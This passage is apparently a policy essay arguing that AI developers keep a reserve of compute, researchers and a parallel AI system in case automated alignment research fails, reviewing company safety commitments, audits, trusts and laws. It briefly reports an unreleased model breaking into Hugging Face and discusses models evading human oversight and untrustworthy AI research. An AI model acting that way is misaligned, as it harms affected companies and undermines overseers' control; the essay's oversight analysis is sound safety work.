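The firm commitments that survived depended on competitors. If Anthropic had such a model and clear evidence that no rival would soon have one, it would delay development until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. It could end the delay once it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If every rival near the frontier could already make such a case, Anthropic would delay until it had matched their safety. If a single rival adopted a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic would make a significant effort to do the same, but wouldn't necessarily delay anything. This last commitment could in principle cover a fallback, but Anthropic would need strong evidence that the rival had one, and developers don't disclose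 their reserves.

Anthropic's main reason was that a careful developer might make the world less safe by pausing alone. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this hadn't yet happened. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but thought that would undermine the policy's purpose. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition".

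Gan's model of the race, described earlier, only partly supports this argument. When one of its three developers holds back alone, the chance of catastrophe still falls, but only about a quarter as much as if all three held back. But Gan assumes that a developer that slows down keeps its compute and continues its safety research. If it would instead lose customers, investors and eventually its researchers, Anthropic's argument is stronger.

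The argument is much weaker when used to justify dropping a fallback. By the earlier estimate, a 5% reserve in interruptible use would delay a developer by about three days over an 18-month race, which would hardly let careless rivals set the pace.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI call the revision Anthropic's most significant yet. Mowshowitz is harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He adds that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. In Anthropic's defence, it had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. By 8 July 2026 Anthropic had issued four more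 versions, making nine in less than three years. A developer that promised a reserve on the same terms could withdraw it at any time without breaking its promise.

Anthropic came close to making the case for a fallback in version 3.0, as it did in its later warnings to investors. It warned that AI systems might come to do much of the research behind its risk assessments, which could make much of the evidence suspect. Anthropic planned to keep complete records of AI development and use AI to search them for problems. That might reveal a serious fault, but it wouldn't provide a replacement for the AI systems doing the research.

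In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception for competition to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for dangerous abilities and what safeguards those abilities require. Under the new clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

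The requirement to announce any adjustment is useful because outsiders would know that OpenAI had lowered its standards. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. A similar exception in a rule about keeping a reserve could be worse than having no rule, because a developer can't see whether its rivals have reserves and could easily persuade itself that they don't.

### Teams and departures

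In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded another team, Mission Alignment. Closing a team doesn't always reduce a developer's fallback, since its members may continue similar work elsewhere in the company. Resignations are more damaging. According to Kahn, by May 2024 OpenAI had lost at least six safety researchers in the preceding months, besides Sutskever and Leike. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, and that several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.

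Resignations like these can hurt a company that breaks its promises. Top researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep them. But there are limits to what OpenAI will tolerate from employees, and on 1 October it fired three for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Resignations also have a drawback as a way of protecting a fallback, because the people most likely to leave over its absence are often the ones who could do alignment research without the main AI system.

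### Promises kept at a cost

The clearest case of a developer keeping a burdensome promise is OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model in August 2026. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

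OpenAI acted quickly on its early evidence about Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it concluded only the night before its 7 August announcement that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules, as the framework required.

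OpenAI said on 18 August that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many Astra jobs were still on hold that day, as was OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. Earlier evidence showed only that it could shift chips quickly, but this shows that it gave alignment high priority in an emergency.

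OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most powerful hacking tools. It also warned customers that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work by mistake, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). These safeguards were a real sacrifice, since OpenAI expected them to annoy paying customers.

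OpenAI was acting on more than a promise, since it would have had strong reasons to improve its security without any framework. Another of its unreleased models had just broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company gave that incident as a reason for its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. The framework may become weaker or stronger, since OpenAI was already rewriting it by mid-August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

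Still, OpenAI's two-week pause gives some idea of how much lost training a developer will tolerate. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so pausing one kind of training for that long loses about as much of that training as leaving 4% of the chips used for it idle all year. At least for the training it paused, OpenAI accepted a loss about as large as a 5% reserve would cause when it could see the danger.

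Anthropic's best example of a kept promise is from May 2025, when it activated its third level of safeguards for the models that might need them, as its original policy required. They include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, mainly to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic acted as a precaution, without being certain that its models had crossed the relevant threshold. It describes the cost as reasonable, and Mowshowitz agrees that it put the safeguards in place. Anthropic therefore kept the part of its policy that it could afford, but before the later levels became expensive, it withdrew its promise to pause.

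Anthropic paused some of its training later in 2026, after it had dropped its general promise to pause. The pause is therefore better evidence of how the company responds to a visible incident than of how well it keeps promises.

### Why some promises held

| Promise | What happened | Who could check | Who could relax it | Likely result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of 2023 compute for superintelligence alignment | Team got far less, sources say; OpenAI says it upholds the pledge | Staff who knew the compute budget | Executives, one request at a time | Slower research, resignations, bad publicity |
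| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Withdrawn in February 2026 | Anyone could read the policy, but only insiders could fully check the safeguards | Anthropic | Criticism, and perhaps harm from an unsafe model |
| Anthropic: third level of safeguards | Activated in May 2025 | Outsiders, in part, by trying to get past the filters | Anthropic | Misuse soon after release |
| OpenAI: stricter safeguards for Critical models | Applied to Astra from August 2026 | Mainly OpenAI, with some outside testing | OpenAI | Another break-in, possibly within days |

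The Superalignment team knew that it was short of chips, but the public had no figures to compare with the pledge, and the shortfall took ten months to become public. Anthropic's retreat became public the same day it happened, because the company publishes its policy with a list of changes. In version 3.0, Anthropic also promised that no agreement with staff would stop them from raising safety concerns in public, and that an outside reviewer would check about once a year whether the company had followed its main procedures. The review would help to expose a missing reserve if keeping one were among those procedures, but it would not assess whether the procedures worked.

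Promises also differ in how easily a company can abandon them. OpenAI could abandon its 20% pledge without anyone deciding to, because executives could refuse each request for chips based on that quarter's priorities. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose any change, and the board must approve it after consulting the company's trust. If Anthropic justifies a risky decision largely by citing the risks that other developers already create, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. These steps make it harder to weaken the policy by accident, but they don't prevent a company from weakening it deliberately if its leaders agree that the promise has become too expensive.

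The consequences of breaking a promise seem to best explain whether developers keep it. If OpenAI had left Astra poorly secured and its agents had attacked another company, the damage could have come within days, while politicians and reporters were already watching. When it refused chips to alignment researchers in 2023, customers wouldn't have noticed, and any harm from the missing research was years away. Cutting a reserve is much more like refusing those chips, because the developer saves money immediately and suffers for it only if an emergency comes.

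The time it takes to keep a promise is probably another reason, though four promises from two companies are too few to separate its effect from those of the other reasons. OpenAI's hardest decisions about Astra took a few weeks, but delivering 20% of its 2023 compute steadily over four years would have meant protecting that compute in 16 quarterly budgets. Even with a 95% chance of avoiding a cut in each budget, the chance of avoiding one in all 16 would be only 44%.

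## How could a developer bind itself to keep a reserve?

A developer that wants to keep its future managers from cutting the reserve needs to make a promise that outsiders can check and that executives can't waive on their own. Outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's 20% pledge, and executives could waive it on their own.

### Writing a promise that outsiders can check

The promise should set the reserve as a share of the developer's current compute, so that the reserve grows with the company. The developer also has to specify when the minimum applies. A daily minimum is safer than a quarterly average, because the developer could meet a 5% average by holding 15% for one month and nothing for the other two.

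The developer must then decide who may draw on the reserve, and for what. Executives who depend on the AI researchers will be slow to admit that they no longer trust them, so it helps to agree on a trigger in advance. IFP, a US think tank, suggests a similar approach to slowing down automated AI research, by setting thresholds for dangerous activities and encouraging companies to move compute and staff elsewhere when an activity passes one. For a reserve, the trigger might be that people repeat 20 of the AI's experiments and get a clearly different result in two or more.

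The developer will probably have to lend some of the reserve to other teams, so its promise needs a deadline for restoring what they borrow. It also needs an automatic penalty, which should slow capability research because a company that had lost interest in alignment might not mind suspending alignment work.

A promise about compute could read:

> Every day until the end of 2029, the company will reserve at least 5% of the compute it owns or rents for jobs it can stop within 24 hours. The head of the fallback team may take this compute to repeat or continue alignment research, and will tell the board the same day. If the share falls below 5% for any other reason, the company will restore it within 14 days. If it misses that deadline, it will start no large training run until it has restored the full 5%.

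A promise about people should cover recent practice as well as headcount:

> Until the end of 2029, the company will employ at least 100 researchers who have each designed, run and interpreted an alignment experiment without using its main AI system in the past 90 days. Other managers may borrow up to ten of them at a time, for no more than 30 days each. If a researcher leaves, the company will replace them within six months. If the number falls below 80, the company will not let its AI systems take over any further kind of research until the number is back to 100.

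For a parallel AI system, the developer has to promise both ability and some independence from the main one:

> Until the end of 2029, the company will keep a second AI system that the fallback team can put to work on alignment research within 72 hours. Every quarter, an outside evaluator will give both systems the same finished research problems. The second system must solve at least 70% as many as the main one, and must repeat no more than a third of the main system's wrong conclusions. If it fails either test, the company will replace or retrain it within six months, and will not release a more capable main system until the second system passes both.

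All the numbers in these draft promises are assumptions, and a real promise would also have to define terms such as "large training run". But an outsider with access to the company could tell whether it had kept each promise.

### Auditing the compute

The most detailed plan for checking how a company uses its chips is Dean and Larsen's, published for the AI Futures Project in November 2026. It is designed to verify that a company claiming to slow down has moved compute away from capability research. With a few additions, the records used for that check would also cover a reserve.

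The company first logs every job on its chips. For a research job, the log records the owner, the type of chip, the hours used, the code and the data. If an AI agent launched the job, the log also identifies the agent. An auditor of the fallback could use this last field to see whether the main AI system had started an experiment that people were supposed to be running without it.

Next, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit and uses both AI and people to sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Work that helps both safety and capability counts as capability research. The company then publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 other projects chosen at random, weighted by compute used. An outside auditor verifies the report and lists any discrepancies it couldn't resolve.

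A 5% reserve filled with interruptible capability experiments would not show up separately in such a report. To show it, the company would have to mark each job that runs on reserved chips and record how quickly the job can be stopped and who has the authority to stop it. The 64% for capability research in Dean and Larsen's example could then appear as 59% for ordinary work and 5% for interruptible work.

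Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong incentive to cheat, and the line between capability research and other work is hard to draw. They estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could hide an entire 5% reserve.

An auditor can check a reserve without deciding what each job is for. It can pick 30 of the marked jobs at random, again in proportion to compute, and ask the company to stop them. If jobs that can't stop in time occupy a tenth of the reserve, the auditor has a 96% chance of finding at least one. It could also recall the whole reserve without warning for one day each quarter. In the cost example, where the reserved chips do $800 million of useful work a year, four lost days would cost about $9 million, plus the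 cost of restarting the jobs. The fallback team could recover part of that by using those days for practice.

Auditors can also avoid some arguments about what counts as alignment research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that auditors of safety compute check only that the company publishes all the resulting code and outputs, with limited exceptions. A company has little reason to use those chips for secret capability work if it must publish the results. This check would suit the fallback team's repeats of the AI's experiments, though publishing them all would sometimes reveal capability methods from the original work.

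### Measuring people and their skills

Compute records are weak evidence of whether researchers could take over the work. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use very little compute as negligible when classifying capability research, which is sensible if the aim is to slow AI progress. But a fallback team may practise mostly on small experiments, which would barely show up in a compute report.

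In March 2026, Chan and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, proposed 14 measures for tracking the automation of AI research, several of which would help here. The easiest to collect is the number and seniority of researchers on each team, since personnel departments already keep those records. But Chan and colleagues warn that headcount could stay high or even rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable while some tasks still depend on them. A team could therefore stay fully staffed and still lose the ability to work without AI.

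A record of how researchers spend their time would come closer. Software could sort what is on their screens into direct research, such as writing code, designing experiments and interpreting data, and work with AI, such as giving it instructions and reviewing its output. Chan and colleagues would report the mean and median share of time for each activity across all researchers. For a fallback, the developer should instead report how many people do at least a minimum amount of direct research. If 100 people out of 1,000 practised every week and the rest never did, the median would be zero, even though the company had a full fallback team. The software would raise privacy problems, and something other than the main AI system would have to do the sorting.

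Hours of practice don't guarantee good research, so Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking defects. A company would randomly sample the code, data analyses and training logs its AI produces, and record who reviewed each item, what was wrong with it and when the problem was found. If reviewers on the fallback team caught fewer serious defects each quarter, the company would have reason to doubt the reserve, because the reviewers' skills might be fading or the AI's mistakes might be getting harder to see. Defects in research papers are the hardest to count, because experts disagree about them and some surface only years later.

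The most direct test is to give the same research tasks to people alone, to AI alone and to mixed teams. Chan and colleagues propose this mainly to measure how much people still contribute, but the results for people working alone would also show what a developer could do after switching off its AI. The test is expensive because it takes many hours of skilled people's time, and the results depend heavily on which people and tasks the company picks. A company that already kept 100 researchers in practice at working without AI would have much of this data. Chan and colleagues recommend sharing the more sensitive measures only with auditors or government officials, and a company could do that and still let an auditor publish a pass or fail result.

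### Letting evaluators inside

Someone has to run these checks, and Anthropic has begun to let outsiders work inside the company. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has given a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how it allocates compute.

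An embedded evaluator could talk to the researchers whose requests for chips the company had refused. The Superalignment team's shortage at OpenAI took ten months to become public. An embedded evaluator might have heard about it within weeks if its job had included checking the pledge. No embedded evaluator is known to have been asked to check a reserve.

Anthropic can require evaluators to remove confidential information from what they publish. In its first assessment of this kind, METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. These terms would be enough for checking a reserve. The evaluator would only have to report whether the company met its 5% minimum on every day of the quarter, which would tell rivals almost nothing useful.

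Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It doesn't meet that standard with Accenture, because it pays the firm. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but accepts free use of AI from the companies it works with, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

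The developer also grants this access voluntarily, so it could empty its reserve and then end the evaluators' access before they reported it. The promise should therefore count loss of access as a breach.

### A board or trust

Evaluators can reveal that a developer has broken its promise, but they can't stop it from openly withdrawing the promise. The pressure to withdraw is greatest when the developer is falling behind. Suppose a company is six months behind its rivals and its managers want to use the reserve to catch up. By the earlier estimate, the interruptible chips would gain it only a few days over an 18-month race. But the parallel system costs $640 million a year, and worried managers may pursue even a small gain.

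Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, is the best-known attempt to give outsiders power over such decisions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security. Under the structure Anthropic filed in October 2026, its seven co-founders have 50.1% of the voting power through one special share, which they hold through a company called Founder LLC (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). This majority covers almost everything except the trust's choice of directors (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). It lapses if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

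The trust would influence a reserve only indirectly, because it chooses directors and doesn't set budgets. Its influence can also be weaker in practice than its formal powers suggest. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that in early October the trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats but had left one empty. With six directors, a vote on waiving the promise could end in a tie, which the chief executive would break.

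A large enough majority of shareholders can also check the trustees' power, and the required majority rises over time, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The account, by lawyers who helped design the trust, calls it "a kind of modest experiment". If the founders' shares count in such a vote, nobody could assemble that majority without the founders. Outsiders can't tell whether those shares count, because the trust agreement isn't public.

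Even fully independent trustees might agree to a waiver. They own no shares, so the company's losses are less likely to sway them, but its managers would argue that a safety-minded company that drops out of the race can no longer influence it. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it withdrew its promise to pause. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can raise safety standards across the industry by example, and that this works better when the company is in the lead. A trustee who believed that could conclude in good faith that the company should use the reserved chips to catch up.

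A veto with a delay would help more than a veto alone. If the trust had to consent to any cut and the cut took effect only 12 months later, a company that needed the chips this quarter would gain nothing by asking. The managers could still ask the trust to waive the delay, but they would have to argue openly for breaking a rule made for this situation. Anthropic's charter already contains a similar protection. According to loops, nobody can convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock without the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders.

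### Money paid in advance

A developer could also pay an outside body, with money it could not take back, to rent the reserved chips. The developer could use the chips for interruptible work until that body recalled them. If the developer paid three years ahead, abandoning the promise would save it nothing until the money ran out. It could top up the payment every year to keep three years funded.

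In the cost example, the developer would pay $3 billion at the start instead of $1 billion a year. If it could earn 8% on the money, paying early would cost it about $240 million in lost returns over three years, or $80 million a year. That would raise the annual carrying cost of the chips from $200 million to $280 million, which is a high but not absurd price for putting the chips beyond the managers' control.

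A cheaper version is a deposit that the developer loses if it breaks the promise. The deposit deters a breach if

$$p \times F > G$$

where $F$ is the deposit, $p$ is the chance that auditors discover the breach, and $G$ is what the developer gains before they do. For a developer worth $1 trillion that saw little danger, a 5% interruptible reserve cost roughly $3 billion in lost chances over 18 months, by the earlier estimate, or $500 million a quarter. If auditors have an even chance of noticing a missing reserve within a quarter, the deposit must exceed $1 billion. With surprise recalls that almost always expose it, a little over $500 million would do.

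The closest real example is Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, more than the $160 million the fallback team in the example would cost. So a developer can plan to spend this much on safety work outside the company. But Anthropic has only stated an expectation and hasn't said it paid the money in advance, so it may be able to spend less if it falls behind.

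An outside body that relied on the developer for its next payment might release the chips when the developer pleaded hardship, which is another reason for several companies to share the funding. Any outside body would also lack the developer's models, code and past experiments, which the fallback team would need. The developer would therefore have to grant access to them when it made the promise, before it had any reason to refuse.

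### Long contracts with researchers

A three-year contract with guaranteed pay makes a fallback team more expensive to close, but it doesn't prevent the developer from moving the team to capability research. If the developer shut down a team of 100 after one year, it would still owe them about $200 million in pay. But a company that was falling behind would want to reassign scarce researchers rather than dismiss them.

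The contract would therefore have to let researchers refuse a transfer, or leave with the rest of their pay if the company insisted. Part of their pay could also depend on passing regular exercises without the main AI system, which would give them a reason to keep their skills up after the company had lost interest. Such a contract would appeal most to people who care about alignment, and might help the company recruit them. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of one responsible practice, and that rivals became interested in it when candidates told them this was their reason.

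Contracts are still the weakest of these protections when a company is falling behind its competitors. No contract can keep a researcher from resigning to take a much better offer. Researchers who own shares also lose money when the company falls behind, so many would agree to help with the next model if asked. A manager could ask them one at a time, each for a few months, without proposing to close the team. To guard against this, the company could agree to report every transfer to an outside evaluator without shares, who would see the team shrinking before it was gone.

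## What could law or a joint agreement require?

A developer that binds itself to keep a reserve is still at a disadvantage to rivals that keep none. By the earlier estimate, a 5% reserve in interruptible use delays a developer by about three days over an 18-month race, which slightly lowers its chance of winning. If three equal developers all hold the same reserve, they all finish about three days later and each keeps its one-in-three chance. A common rule would therefore leave them with only the carrying cost, at least while no rival outside the rule is close behind.

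### What current rules require

None of the main rules for frontier developers requires fallback capacity. The closest is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give the people responsible for severe risks resources appropriate to those risks, including staff, money, information and computing power, and to have management oversee those resources. The Code sets no amounts and doesn't address whether those people could work without the company's own AI. A regulator could argue that resources aren't appropriate if a single faulty AI system could disable them all, but that would be a very broad reading of a general phrase.

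Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the underlying AI Act is binding. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate for a year. That is slightly more than the $1.8 billion that a year of fallback would cost at its scale.

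California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The law doesn't tell developers how much to spend, but if a developer wrote a 5% reserve into its framework, California's attorney general could sue it for failing to keep one. This gives a voluntary promise a little legal force. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and the developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Unless each day counted as a separate violation, the fine would be trivial next to the $1 billion a year that the fallback costs in the example.

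New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans. It requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that such transparency is no longer enough. It calls for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and for penalties that depend on global revenue and rise for repeat offences. To address the risk of losing control of AI, it suggests building infrastructure to contain or shut down systems. This infrastructure would help a developer stop its AI researchers, but it would not help the developer replace them.

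The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a promise by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It asks for four layers of oversight, as described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it, and an independent committee of the board receives their reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

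The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could meet every date before any audit takes place.

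Gan points out that the accord sets aside no compute for safety research. Still, a company could list a fallback in its December roadmap, which would give its auditor something specific to check. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could discuss a common minimum at those meetings.

### A minimum share for safety

In the best-known proposal for a minimum share, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The nearest available comparison is Anthropic's 6% of research compute, which leaves out staff and some safety-related work. At the company's third-quarter pace, a third of its research compute would be worth between $6.6 billion and $8.8 billion a year, several times the cost of a fallback. But a developer could meet the requirement by giving the whole third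 to AI researchers, which would add nothing to its fallback.

In the paper on allocating compute, Gan works out what a larger safety share might achieve. The analysis starts from the same full-speed scenario as the race model, but a regulator raises the safety share above 5%. The regulator limits customers' losses over the 18-month takeoff to 11.5% of the value they would have received, or about two months of service.

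Safety knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

$$y(s) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

where $s$ is the safety share. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a developer also learns from studying the models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns. Nearly tripling the safety share, from 5% to 14.8%, therefore makes learning only 36% faster.

| Safety share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
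|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% for about 12 months, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling to 5% by about month 15 | 51% |

In the last three schedules, all the extra compute comes from customers, who lose the same amount under each, so the difference between 58% and 51% comes entirely from timing. Early safety compute protects every later stage, and customers lose less by giving it up because the models are weaker and the developer has fewer chips. In a scenario that starts with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the best schedule lowers it to 14%. Like Gan's race results, these figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts.

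Gan's formulas also allow a rough estimate of how much Bengio and colleagues' proposal would reduce risk. Suppose the developer gives safety a third of its research compute, or 18.3% of the total, and takes all of the increase from capability research. The takeoff period then lasts about 1.8 months longer, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 47%. This assumes no rival responds. In Gan's model of a race, developers undo much of the benefit of a safety minimum by speeding up, so a minimum works much better alongside a limit on capability research.

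**Who should give up the compute?** Taking a percentage point of compute from capability research delays the end of the period by about three days. This also gives safety research more time before each new danger, so it reduces the danger by 25% more than taking a point from customers. But customers then wait longer for the best models and for the chips that capability research will release. If they could use all those chips at once, they would lose about 1.7 times as much from each point taken from research as from a point taken from their own service, so customers should give up the compute. It would be better to take the compute from capability research if customers could use none of the released chips.

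Where the compute should come from also depends on the developer. Gan finds that when customer demand is strong, it should come from capability research if research uses more than 64% of the developer's total. Research used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so OpenAI should take the compute from customers. Anthropic should probably take it from research, since 73% of its compute spending doesn't serve paying customers, though that figure includes free users and internal work. A law that named one source for every company could therefore be wrong for one of these two. But if extra compute soon becomes much less useful to customers, as short-run evidence on AI demand suggests, both companies should take the compute from research.

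**Can a law fix the share in advance?** Legislators would have to choose a share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Gan tested 13 possibilities. In the ten where safety work doesn't also advance capability, a constant share chosen in advance did at most 0.15 percentage points worse than the best constant share chosen with full knowledge. Where safety work did speed up capability research, the gap reached 5.9 points, because the regulator could have required a larger safety share but didn't know it. The small gap in the first ten cases is encouraging for a rule about fallback research, since repeating an old experiment seldom makes the next model more powerful. But Gan's fixed share would still leave a 99% chance of catastrophe if the danger continued after the takeoff period.

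A reserve also needs a different schedule from ordinary safety research. In Gan's best schedule, the share for safety research is back to 5% by the last three months, when most of the danger comes, because new knowledge then has little time left to reduce risk. A fallback would be most useful in those same months, when AI is doing nearly all the research and people are least able to take over. A law would do better to set one minimum for safety research, which starts high and may fall, and a separate minimum for the reserve, which stays in place or grows as the handoff goes on.

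### Reserves that other laws require

Rules have required banks, nuclear plant operators and electricity companies to keep capacity they hope not to use. These rules have worked well enough to stay in force, but each has failed in a way that an AI rule could too.

**Banks.** After the 2008 financial crisis, international regulators agreed on a minimum for cash and easily sold assets:

$$\frac{\text{cash and assets the bank can sell quickly}}{\text{net cash it would lose in 30 days of severe stress}} \ge 100\%$$

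The bank pays, because safe assets earn less than loans. Supervisors check the ratio, which the largest American banks calculate every business day.

In March 2020, as the pandemic reached Europe and America, companies rushed to borrow and regulators publicly urged banks to use their reserves. Many banks were reluctant because they feared that investors would take falling reserves as a sign of trouble, and they didn't know how soon they would have to rebuild them. The economist Charles Goodhart had described the problem years earlier with a story about a traveller who reaches a station late at night and finds one taxi waiting. The driver can't take him, because a local rule requires a taxi to be at the station at all times.

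An AI developer could get into the same position if the law simply required it to hold a 5% reserve at all times. The rule should state that using the reserve in an emergency is not a breach, and give the developer a fixed period, perhaps six months, to rebuild it. It could also let the developer tell the regulator at once and the public a few weeks later, so that fear of bad publicity doesn't delay the decision to use the reserve.

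Unlike a minimum share, the bank rule usefully ties the size of the reserve to the emergency. For AI, a regulator could ask how much alignment research a developer would have to finish in the 90 days after switching off its AI researchers, and require it to keep enough people, chips and other AI systems to do that work. Idle chips alone would not be enough. Choosing the emergency is difficult. Silicon Valley Bank, which was exempt from the full ratio because of its size, lost $42 billion of deposits in a single day in March 2023, much faster than the 30-day outflow the rule was designed for.

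In the United States, a nuclear plant with one operating reactor must have at least two licensed senior operators and two other licensed operators on site for every shift. The owner pays their wages, as well as fees that cover most of the costs of the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission stations its own inspectors at each plant. Operators have to pass regular tests, and to keep an active licence they must work at least five 12-hour or seven 8-hour shifts every quarter. A fallback team has similar needs: a minimum number of people, each with recent practice, and an on-site inspector employed by an outside body.

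A minimum staffing level doesn't guarantee that the staff are paying attention. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in a control room that had enough staff. Waiting for something to go wrong is dull work, which is another reason to give a fallback team real research to do.

**Electricity.** Some grid operators pay power stations for being available, as well as for the power they produce. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., buys this availability, called capacity, at auction, and consumers pay for it through their bills. PJM tests the stations and fines those that fail to deliver when it needs them.

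During a severe cold spell in January 2014, 22% of PJM's generating capacity was unavailable. PJM then raised its penalties, but nearly a quarter of its capacity failed in a winter storm in December 2022. Cold had frozen equipment and cut gas supplies at many stations at once, so hundreds of seemingly separate reserves shared a weakness. PJM imposed about $1.8 billion in penalties, then agreed to reduce them by roughly a third.

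If a regulator paid developers to keep AI fallbacks, those that trained their parallel systems in similar ways might all find them faulty in the same month. The regulator might then hesitate, in an emergency, to enforce a penalty large enough to ruin a company. Withholding smaller payments from developers that fail surprise tests would be easier than collecting one huge fine afterwards, but the payments would not be cheap. The cost of PJM's capacity auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion from one auction to the next, partly because of demand from data centres. Reserved chips could become expensive just as quickly in a shortage.

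### Paying with public money

There is a good economic case for a subsidy. In the earlier insurance example, a developer that bears only a third of the loss from a catastrophe values the reserve at a third of what it is worth to everyone. If the government paid two-thirds of the cost, the developer would in principle keep the reserve whenever its value to everyone exceeded its full cost. For three developers, each with a fallback costing $1 billion a year, the subsidy would total $2 billion a year.

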